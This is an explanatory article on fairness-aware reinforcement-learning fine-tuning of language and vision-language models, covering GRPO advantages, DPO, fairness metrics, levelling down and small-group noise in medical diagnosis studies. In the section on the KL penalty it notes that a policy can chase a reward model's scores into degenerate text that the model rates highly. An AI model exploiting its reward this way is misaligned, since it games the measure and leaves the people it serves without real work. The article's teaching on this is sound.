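# Fairness-aware reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language and vision-language models

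## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and performance gaps between groups

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to make chatbots helpful, improve models at mathematics and programming, and train models that read medical images and explain a diagnosis.

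Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning raises the average reward over all prompts. That average can rise while one demographic group, such as patients over 75, benefits little, and the standard algorithms don't check for this. Fairness-aware fine-tuning is a small family of methods that change the training so that such groups gain more. Most of them alter only one or two terms of the standard procedure, and they are hard to follow without knowing that procedure.

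### Models as policies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the model is the policy.

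Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models is simpler than classical reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each action in the classical setting changes the situation the policy faces next, but in the usual language-model set-up an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

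The same description fits a vision-language model, except that the prompt also includes an image. Some of these models only classify. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes one that takes an image with text and returns probabilities for two labels. The clinical models that Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) train in *EQPO* write out their reasoning in ordinary language and then give a diagnosis. Many texts can lead to the same correct diagnosis, which is a good reason to score complete responses instead of training the model to copy a single reference text.

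### One training step

For example, a prompt might consist of a chest X-ray and a question about which finding it shows, with the correct answer recorded in the dataset. The policy generates five responses by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, so the responses usually differ. Each response is a *rollout*, and the five together are a rollout set. A program compares the diagnosis at the end of each rollout with the recorded answer and gives a *reward* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

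Nearly every rollout on an easy image earns a reward of 1, so that reward means little by itself. The algorithm therefore compares each reward with a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, to get the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The magnitude of the advantage determines how strongly the rollout influences the update, and a rollout with an advantage of zero has no influence.

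Most algorithms also limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. They compute the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. A token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and the ratio rises above a set limit, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio falls below one. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

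Real runs use more than five rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm used in much of this work, reports a run with 64 rollouts per question on a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions.

### Where the reward comes from

In the X-ray example, the reward comes from checking the answer against a known label. Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, where a program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Dai and colleagues use the same kind of reward in their main experiments, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Because this reward depends only on the final answer, a rollout that reaches the right diagnosis by citing a feature absent from the image still receives a reward of 1.

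Many prompts have no recorded answer. A request to explain opportunity cost in economics has many good responses, and which is best is partly a matter of taste. For these, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choices. This is the *reward model*. It gives each response a score, and training fits the scores so that

probability that people prefer response A to response B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

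The Bradley–Terry model predicts what share of people prefer option A to option B using only the difference between the options' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted share is about 73%. The model has no term for who made each comparison, so if one group of annotators supplied most of the comparisons, the scores mostly reflect that group's choices.

The two sources are less distinct in practice. The *DeepSeekMath* run took its rewards from a trained scoring model, but that model's training examples came from rule-based checks of correctness. For fairness, it matters most whether the reward is based on a fact that holds for everyone or on the preferences of particular people.

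### The advantage in GRPO

An older and still common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from an extra model that predicts the expected reward. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, does away with it and uses the other rollouts for the same prompt. For a rollout set with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

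Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

Suppose the five rollouts for the X-ray earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16)/5 = 0.24, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.6/0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one has −0.4/0.49, or about −0.82. Advantages calculated this way always add up to zero.

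Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.55 and reduces the advantages to about +1.10 and −0.73 in magnitude. The difference shrinks with larger rollout sets. For right-or-wrong rewards, *SPPO* (2026) reduces the formula to √((1 − p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the fraction of rollouts that are correct. With p = 0.4, these give the +1.22 and −0.82 above.

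If all five rollouts are correct, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, even if it describes a kind of patient case that the policy always gets wrong.

### The KL penalty and direct preference optimization

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too far can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, training maximizes

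average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses y that the policy generates to prompts x. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model counts as log 2, or about 0.69, in that average. The penalty grows large when the policy assigns high probability to responses that the reference model would almost never generate. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

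The standard form of GRPO still includes the penalty, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which pairs it with right-or-wrong rewards. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, partly because an answer check is harder to exploit than a reward model. Dai and colleagues keep it in their clinical objective. The penalty does not distinguish between groups, so if the reference model was already less accurate for older patients, it keeps the policy close to that behaviour just as strongly as any other.

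*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which appeared in 2023, reaches the same goal from human comparisons without a separate reward model and without rollouts. It rests on the fact that the penalized objective above has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving this for r shows that any policy implies a reward, namely β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Put that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy can learn from the comparisons directly. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

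−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls when training raises the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than the rejected one. DPO works from a fixed dataset and computes no advantages, so a fairness method built on it has to act on the loss.

Papers that combine reinforcement-learning fine-tuning with fairness use the word "group" in two senses. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a group is the rollout set, a handful of responses to one prompt. In fairness research, it is a set of people, such as women or patients over 75. The abbreviation GRPO is also ambiguous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a different method, which has no rollout sets and whose groups are groups of people. The version of that method built on DPO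 has the clearer name GR-DPO. From here on, "group" alone means people, and GRPO means only the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*.

### Two kinds of disadvantage

A model can serve a group badly by being wrong more often about its members, and diagnosis is the standard example. After ordinary GRPO training, QoQ-Med3-8B, one of the clinical models that Dai and colleagues tested, had an average accuracy of 76.6%, with a gap of about ten percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. The glaucoma paper defends measuring accuracy gaps because doctors and patients can read them directly as misdiagnoses. Longer text can also cause harm. *FairLLaVA* (Gao, Doermann and Gong, 2026) studies written reports on chest X-rays as well as questions about skin images, and warns of unequal diagnostic narratives.

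In all these cases, every group wants correct answers. A perfect model would satisfy everyone, and a better model can in principle help one group without hurting another. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens when training time and model capacity are limited.

The other kind of disadvantage arises when groups want different answers. In the simplest case, described by Ramesh and colleagues, a majority group prefers response 1 to response 2 for a given prompt, and a minority group prefers the reverse. Opinion questions fit this description, and the paper's experiments use opinion data. These questions have no correct label, so even perfect accuracy can't remove the disadvantage.

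Standard training strongly favours the majority in such a disagreement. Suppose 80% of the comparisons favour response 1 and 20% favour response 2. By the formulas above, a reward model that fits these data gives response 1 a reward that is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 higher. If the reference model found the two responses equally likely, the best policy under the KL penalty produces them in the ratio 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 that is four to one, the same split as among the annotators. At β = 0.1 it is 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never produces the minority's preferred response. DPO has the same optimum because it solves the same problem.

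One remedy, used by Ramesh and colleagues, is to add a description of the user's group to the prompt, so that one policy can give different groups different responses. This removes the direct conflict between groups' preferences, but the policy may still fit a group less well if that group has few comparisons or preferences that are hard to learn. The method also requires knowing which group a user belongs to. Without that information, the policy has to favor one group's preferred responses or alternate between the responses different groups prefer.

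Closing an accuracy gap in diagnosis shows that a method can direct learning towards harder or rarer cases, but not that it can divide influence between people who disagree.

### Where fairness can enter

Assume each prompt belongs to one group. Apart from the KL penalty, standard training maximizes the sum of s_g × J_g over all groups, where s_g is the share of prompts that belong to group g and J_g is the average reward on those prompts. A group's influence on the total therefore depends on its share of the data.

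The most direct change is to multiply each group's term by a weight w_g, which makes the sum Σ w_g × s_g × J_g. A larger weight makes the prompts of a small or badly served group count for more in each update. EQPO, called FairGRPO in the first version of its paper, uses weights that depend on group size and average reward.

A second option is to maximize the smallest J_g, the average reward of the group currently worst off, instead of the sum. GR-DPO follows this principle but uses the DPO loss in place of average reward. Its algorithm also adjusts group weights during training, so its code can look much like that of a weighting method, but the weights depend on the groups' losses and are not set in advance by group size. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that considering only the worst case may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

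Third, developers can change the reward itself by subtracting points from a response that contains a stereotype, or by adding a term that measures how unequally the policy treats groups. This changes what counts as a good response, whereas a group weight or a worst-group objective leaves each response's score unchanged.

Under GRPO, scaling up all the rewards on a group's prompts leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose a developer tries to favour a group by tripling these rewards. The X-ray rollouts then earn 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0. The mean triples to 1.2 and the standard deviation to 1.47, so the advantages remain +1.22 and −0.82. A fixed bonus for every rollout on the group's prompts also has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. A group weight therefore has to be applied to the advantage after this calculation, as in EQPO. A fairness term inside the reward has an effect only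 if it differs between rollouts for the same prompt.

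## How fairness and average performance are measured

Most fairness metrics for diagnostic models start from counts of right and wrong answers in each group. Suppose a model checks the chest X-rays of 100 patients aged 75 or younger and 50 patients over 75 for pneumonia. Twenty patients in each group have pneumonia.

| Group | True positives (ill, detected) | False negatives (ill, missed) | False positives (healthy, flagged) | True negatives (healthy, cleared) |
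|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or younger | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Over 75 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 26 |

With the initials TP, FN, FP and TN for the four counts, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Formula | 75 or younger | Over 75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
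| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 13.3% | 8.3 points |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | .80 | .67 | .13 |

A model that misses every case of a rare disease can still have high accuracy. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, leaves out true negatives and is zero for such a model.

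### From group scores to gaps

For any measure M, the gap between groups is

ΔM = max M_g − min M_g,

where M_g is the score of group g. The gap in true positive rates is the *equal opportunity difference*, 20 points in the example. The gap in false positive rates is the *false positive rate difference* (8.3 points), the gap in false discovery rates is the *predictive parity gap* (5 points), and the *F1 gap* is .13. With more than two groups, a gap ignores everyone between the best and the worst. The standard deviation across groups uses all of them:

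σ = √( (1/G) × Σ (M_g − mean)² ),

where G is the number of groups. With two groups it is half the gap, so .067 for F1 here.

Predictive parity usually means that positive predictions are equally reliable in every group, which is desirable. Dai and colleagues instead use the term for the gap between groups, so their statement that EQPO "cuts predictive parity by 27.2%" means that EQPO narrowed this gap.

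An imperfect model usually can't bring all these gaps to zero if a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 10% of one group and 50% of another are ill, and a model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% in both. The equal opportunity difference and the false positive rate difference are both zero. But accuracy is 72% in the first group and 80% in the second, and the false discovery rates are 75% and 25%, a predictive parity gap of 50 percentage points.

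*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* treats this as a reason to measure accuracy gaps instead of error rates. Its example doesn't work, because it gives two groups a true positive rate of .8 and a false positive rate of .2 but accuracies of 70% and 90%, when any group with those rates has an accuracy of 80%. Groups with the same error rates can still differ in accuracy when a model recognises ill patients better than healthy ones, or the reverse. But this is also a drawback of measuring accuracy gaps, because a gap may then come from a difference in how common the disease is in each group.

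Many medical imaging studies use AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUC gap, the difference in AUC between groups, as its main fairness metric because it doesn't depend on one decision threshold. It treats demographic parity, the requirement that a model flag the same share of every group, as supplementary because the true share of ill patients may differ between groups. AUC requires a numerical risk score for each patient, but the clinical models in the EQPO experiments write out a diagnosis. Dai and colleagues extract that diagnosis from the text, so they rely on accuracy, F1 and the error rates.

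### Averaging over classes and datasets

The EQPO experiments cover seven datasets, each with two to fourteen possible labels. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and compute every measure for each group. They average the results over the labels in each dataset, then over the datasets, and finally calculate the gaps between groups.

This order makes accuracy look higher than a reader might expect. If the model puts a mammogram in the wrong one of five categories, its answer is wrong for two of the five yes-or-no questions, one for each category, and right for the other three. A model that picks the right category for 70% of patients therefore has an accuracy of 1 − 0.3 × 2/5, or 88%.

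Averaging before taking the gap also lets disparities cancel. A model that performs worse for women on CT scans and better for them on skin images may show no overall gap between the sexes. One training method can also produce a narrower overall gap than another but a wider gap on a particular dataset. For MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model with about four billion parameters, the overall F1 gap was slightly narrower after EQPO than after GRPO (.072 against .075). On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the gap was wider after EQPO (.084 against .061).

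### Levelling down

A narrower gap can mean that the worse-off group gained or that the better-off group lost. Compare three invented models, each tested on the same two groups of equal size:

| Model | F1, better-off group | F1, worse-off group | Average F1 | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .60 | .40 | .500 | .20 |
| B | .55 | .50 | .525 | .05 |
| C | .40 | .40 | .400 | 0 |

B improves on A because the worse-off group's score rises by .10 and the average also rises, although the better-off group's score falls by .05. C has the smallest gap of the three, but neither group does better than in A. The gap narrows only because the better-off group does worse, which is called *levelling down*. This can't be seen from the worse-off group's score alone, since it is .40 in both A and C.

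*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that standard fairness measures often lead to levelling down. If a measure is based only on how performance differs between groups, lowering the best group's performance counts as much as raising the worst group's. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" and says it conflicts with the field's stated aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. It allows that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but finds that researchers do not collect or report the information needed to justify it.

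*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* evaluates performance and disparity together to distinguish gaps that narrow because the worse-off group improves from gaps that narrow because the better-off group declines. With two groups, if the average over patients rises and the gap narrows, the worse-off group must have improved. With three or more groups, the worst score can fall even when both conditions hold. For example, if scores of .60, .30 and .30 become .58, .58 and .29, the average rises from .40 to .48 and the gap narrows from .30 to .29, but the worst score falls.

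### The equity-scaled score

Another approach is to merge performance and fairness into one number. Dai and colleagues take theirs from *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of medical imaging models:

equity-scaled score = average performance / (1 + σ).

When F1 is measured from 0 to 1, this formula hardly penalises gaps. The standard deviation can't exceed .5, so the formula divides the average by at most 1.5. A model with group F1 scores of .90 and .30 has an equity-scaled F1 of .60/1.30, or .46, the same as a model that scores .46 for both groups.

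On MedGemma-4B, for example, EQPO-ND, the variant of EQPO that trains without demographic labels, has the best equity-scaled F1 of the seven methods in the main table of the EQPO paper (.3331, against .2998 for plain GRPO). But its F1 gap is wider than GRPO's (.1067 against .0795). It ranks first because its average F1 is higher (.3513 against .3123) and the penalty for its standard deviation of .0547 lowers the score by only about 5%.

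The ranking also depends on the unit. If F1 runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the standard deviation for EQPO-ND becomes 5.47 and the formula divides the average by 6.47. EQPO-ND then drops from first place to fourth, behind EQPO, GRPO and a combination of GRPO with a worst-group method. The order of the three invented models also changes. On the 0-to-1 scale, their equity-scaled scores are .455 for A, .512 for B and .400 for C, so B, the model with the real gain, ranks first. On the 0-to-100 scale, the scores are 4.5, 15 and 40, and C, the levelled-down model, ranks first by a wide margin.

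In the *FairLLaVA* study of written X-ray reports, Bhosale and colleagues use the larger scale and replace the standard deviation in the formula with the full gap. One of their quality scores, GREEN, uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors in a report. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B averages 16.1 on GREEN, with a gap of 1.88 points between racial groups. The fairness-trained FairLLaVA averages 34.3, with a gap of 9.97. The equity-scaled scores are 5.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.11 for FairLLaVA, so Qwen2.5-7B ranks higher even though its average GREEN score is less than half of FairLLaVA's. Bhosale and colleagues call such cases an artefact of poor overall performance combined with small gaps.

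*Fair Distillation* (2024) divides either the standard deviation across groups or the largest difference between them by overall performance, so the result does not depend on the unit. Using the standard deviation, models A, B and C score .20, .048 and 0. This solves the scaling problem but measures only disparity, so C again looks best, and no single number of this kind can replace the group scores.

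### Useless classifiers that look fair

The extreme case of levelling down is a model that gives everybody the same answer. *FairTune* (2023), a study of fine-tuning for medical images, warns that error-rate and selection-rate gaps can be trivially small when a model has no useful performance. The EQPO experiments included such a case.

ISIC-2020 is a collection of skin-lesion images labelled malignant or benign. After GRPO training, the general-purpose model Qwen-2.5-VL-7B had true and false positive rates of .500 on this dataset in all four age groups and for both sexes. These rates are averages over the two labels. A model that always answered "benign" would get exactly the same figures, because both rates would be 1 for the label "benign", which it gives to every image, and 0 for "malignant", which it never gives.

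A coin toss would produce the same two rates, but its accuracy would be about 50%. The model's accuracy was between 89% and 99%, depending on age, which is what always answering "benign" achieves when few lesions are malignant. The false discovery rates also fit this explanation, since they are half the error rate in every age group. So the model found no cancers, even among patients over 75, where about 11% of the images were malignant, yet the equal opportunity difference and the false positive rate difference were both zero.

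EQPO did not fix this. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B had nearly the same figures on ISIC-2020 after EQPO, and so did MedGemma-4B. MedGemma-4B was slightly useful after plain GRPO, yet it scored worse on fairness. Its rates imply that it detected about 7% of the malignant lesions in patients aged 51 to 75, with no false alarms in that group. These detections raised its equal opportunity difference across age groups to four points, compared with zero after EQPO.

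False discovery rates are even more erratic. If a model never diagnoses a malignant lesion, the rate for that label is 0 divided by 0, and the published figures fit a convention that counts this as 0, a perfect score. One wrong diagnosis of malignancy, with no correct ones, changes the rate to 1 and raises the group's average over the two labels by about .5. After GRPO, MedGemma-4B had a false discovery rate of .505 for patients aged 26 to 50 and between .007 and .056 for the other age groups. A few false alarms in the 26-to-50 group would produce this pattern. The predictive parity gap can therefore narrow a great deal just because a model stops diagnosing a rare disease.

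### The glaucoma study

The glaucoma study mentioned above has a milder form of the same weakness, and its groups are very small. Gu, Liu, Zhang and Wang used no reinforcement learning. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labelled eye images with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. One variant gave patients from rarer ethnic groups more weight, up to a factor of ten. The accuracy gap between ethnic groups fell from 3.80% with ordinary LoRA to 1.17% with this variant, which the paper describes as a 69% reduction, "while maintaining 53.15% overall accuracy".

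An accuracy of 53.15% on a yes-or-no question is close to chance. The model scored 50.15% before any training, with a randomly initialised output layer. The paper doesn't report how many test patients have glaucoma, so we can't tell whether 53.15% is better than always giving the same answer. If half of them do, the model is slightly better than chance, but if 54% are in one class, always predicting that class would beat every model in the study.

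The percentages for each group correspond to these numbers of patients:

| Ethnicity | Test patients | Correct, ordinary LoRA | Correct, reweighted LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic | 1,816 | 970 | 965 |
| Hispanic | 76 | 43 | 41 |
| Unknown | 108 | 57 | 57 |

Hispanic patients, the smallest group, were the best served under ordinary LoRA. The gap narrowed because the reweighted model got two fewer Hispanic patients right. No group improved, so this is levelling down, though a difference of two patients could easily be chance. Even if the two models disagreed only on those two patients, both disagreements would go the same way half the time if neither model were better.

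The study also tested a penalty on the accuracy gap. The gap was 2.10% with a weak penalty, 6.04% with a medium one and 2.01% with a strong one. Ordinary LoRA had a gap of 3.80%. Compared with it, the medium penalty produced one more correct answer for a Hispanic patient and one fewer for a patient of unknown ethnicity, and those two answers account for the entire rise to 6.04%. This difference doesn't need the paper's explanation, which is over-optimisation for the minority group.

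### Noise in small groups

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n test patients from that group has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) across samples. For the 76 Hispanic patients this is about 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, which is too wide to detect differences of two or three points.

Noise also tends to inflate the measured gap between the best and worst groups, because the best score is usually partly due to good luck and the worst partly due to bad luck. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every group and each group has 50 test patients. The expected measured gap in accuracy is about 6 percentage points with two groups, 12 with four and 17 with ten, although the true gap is zero. With four groups of 1,000 patients, it is still between 2 and 3 points.

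Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group disparities they examined. For the variance across K groups they give an exact expression:

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σ σ_k²,

where σ_k² is the sampling variance of group k's score. This suggests a correction: estimate the last term from the group sizes and subtract it.

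Confidence intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. Each draw adds more sampling noise, so the intervals centre on an inflated disparity and can miss the true one far too often. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a second correction for the resampling. On Adult, a widely used dataset on income, the ordinary methods showed significant disparities that disappeared under the corrected method. Some combinations of race and gender in that dataset have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

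Some groups in the EQPO experiments are very small. PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs of skin lesions, has 459 test images. For patients aged 18 to 25, every true positive rate that Dai and colleagues report is a multiple of one fourteenth, which fits a label with only seven patients. The F1 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B for this age group was .917 after GRPO and .364 after EQPO. Since each of the seven datasets counts equally, this drop alone lowers the age group's overall F1 by about .08, compared with a total F1 gap of .097 for the GRPO model.

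Training adds a second kind of noise. Two runs of the same method on the same data produce different models, because the rollouts and the order of the prompts differ. The glaucoma study used a single run of each method. Dai and colleagues report several, and the spread is sometimes as large as the effect. For MedGemma-4B, an appendix gives a mean F1 gap of .0919 for EQPO-ND with a standard deviation of .0210 across runs, against .0753 and .0059 for GRPO. The difference between the means is smaller than the first standard deviation, so it is unclear whether EQPO-ND really widens the gap. (The main table's .1067 and .0795 are for the same two methods. Both captions describe averages over four runs, and the paper doesn't explain why the figures differ.)

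### Pareto fronts and tests of significance

Dai and colleagues compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in one training run. They plot each checkpoint's F1 on validation data against one minus its F1 gap, and draw a *Pareto front* for each training method. The front is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other. The EQPO front lies beyond the GRPO front, and they report that several EQPO checkpoints beat the best GRPO checkpoint on both criteria.

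Such a plot shows which combinations of performance and fairness a run passed through, and a developer can use it to choose a checkpoint. It is weaker evidence that one method offers better trade-offs than another. The front consists of the best results among many noisy ones, so it overstates how well the same checkpoints would do on new patients, and another run might produce a different front. A levelled-down model can also be on the front. Among the three invented models, B beats A on both average F1 and the F1 gap, but C, the levelled-down model, stays on the front because its gap is zero.

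A significance test can miss a real difference between groups if there are too few patients. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in one group and 70% in another, and each group has 50 test patients, a standard test misses the difference about four times in five. In the glaucoma study, the remaining gap of 1.17% is between 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points in favour of one group to about 16 points in favour of the other, so the result is compatible with both equality and a large disparity.

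To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. For a margin of five percentage points and an accuracy near 80%, this takes about 500 patients in each group even if the measured difference is zero. Similarly, Lum and colleagues' corrected result on the Adult dataset removes the evidence for a disparity but does not establish that there is none.

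### What a report should contain

Two studies of fairness in medical imaging come close to a workable standard. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark, and *FairTune* both measure the average AUC and the AUC of each subgroup, with particular attention to the gap and the worst-case score. With every group's score, a reader can compute any of the gaps above, see whether a gap closed because the lower-scoring group improved or the higher-scoring group got worse, and notice a model that gives everyone the same answer.

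A report on a fairness method should give at least each group's score before and after training, the average score, the worst group's score, the spread over several training runs, and the size of each group. For true positive rates, the relevant size is the number of patients in the group who have the disease. In the pneumonia example, 20 of the 50 older patients have the disease, so detecting one more case would raise their rate by five percentage points.

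## How the standard objective divides training between groups

Some demographic groups influence GRPO training far more than others, even though the formula has no term for demographics. The difference comes partly from how many prompts each group has and partly from how often the policy already answers those prompts correctly.

### The number of prompts

A group's influence on the update depends on its share of the prompts. If a training set contains 900 chest X-rays from patients aged 75 or younger and 100 from patients over 75, and the prompts are otherwise alike, the younger patients account for 90% of the update.

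This share measures how much a group influences training, not how much it benefits. Most of what a policy learns from younger patients' X-rays probably applies to older patients too, so a small group can improve a good deal without contributing much. The small group is at a disadvantage where its cases look different from those of the larger group.

### The pass rate

The *pass rate* p is the probability that a rollout for a given prompt is correct. In a large rollout set with right-or-wrong rewards, a fraction p of the rollouts are correct. By the formulas given earlier for correct and wrong rollouts, the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is

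p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.60 |
| .5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| .1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact version for rollout sets of any size. If k of n rollouts are correct, the prompt's contribution to the update, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is

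(√(k(n − k))/n) × (average gradient of the correct rollouts − average gradient of the wrong ones),

where a rollout's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is half the average size of the advantage. It is largest when half the rollouts are correct.

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so it doesn't always favour the better-served group. If the pass rates are .8 and .7, the worse-served group has the larger average advantage (0.92 against 0.80). If they are .3 and .2, the better-served group has the larger average, by the same margin.

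A group's average pass rate can also be misleading. If the policy always gets half of a group's prompts right and always gets the other half wrong, the average is 0.5, but the group contributes nothing to the update.

### Silent prompts

A prompt is *silent* on a given training step if all its rollouts earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. With n rollouts, this happens with probability

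pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a pass rate of .05, the probability that ten rollouts all pass or all fail is .95¹⁰ plus a negligible amount, or about 60%. With a pass rate of .5, it is about 0.2%.

Suppose older patients supply 10% of the prompts, and the pass rate is .05 on every older patient's X-ray and .5 on every younger patient's. With very large rollout sets, the average size of an advantage would be 0.44 for older patients and 1 for younger ones, so older patients would account for 4.6% of the total size of the advantages. With ten rollouts per prompt, the averages would fall to 0.26 and 0.94, and the older patients' share would fall to 3.0%. If the younger patients' pass rate were .95 instead, both groups would have the same average and the older patients' share would be 10%.

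Silent prompts are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. From these rates, they calculated that 44% of the problems would be silent with eight rollouts and 17% with 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never, so many silent prompts are problems it already solves reliably.

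Dai and colleagues argue that GRPO provides no training signal on "precisely the hard minority cases on which the policy uniformly fails". It also provides none on easy cases on which the policy always succeeds, but there the policy has little left to learn. The argument assumes that the minority's cases are harder, which depends on the dataset. Dai and colleagues report that gaps between groups widened during ordinary GRPO training, but that alone doesn't show that the missing training signal was the cause.

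*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which each prompt affected training and found that hard prompts contributed less often. With eight rollouts, they contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When hard prompts did contribute, dividing by the standard deviation scaled up their advantages by about 17% more than those of easy prompts. The difference between hard and easy prompts therefore came mainly from how often they produced any signal.

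Group weights can't fix this, because a zero advantage multiplied by any weight is still zero. In the X-ray example, a weight of about 33 would give the older patients half of the total. That half would come only from the roughly 40 prompts in 100 that are not silent. Nearly four in five of those would have exactly one correct rollout, so with this weight a lucky guess would have a very large effect on the policy.

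Generating more rollouts helps unless a prompt's pass rate is exactly zero. At a pass rate of .05, 64 rollouts reduce the silent share from 60% to about 4%. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a prompt needs 69 rollouts to produce 95% of the update it would produce with unlimited rollouts, while a prompt with a pass rate of .5 needs only 11. Using the same number of rollouts for every prompt therefore gives groups with many very hard prompts a smaller fraction of their full update.

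*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of GRPO, uses a different remedy. Its *dynamic sampling* removes prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong and replaces them, so that every batch has the same number of useful prompts. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't restore the balance between groups. If the replacements come from the same pool, about 96% of the prompts kept in the X-ray example belong to younger patients, and the older patients' share of the total advantage remains 3.0%.

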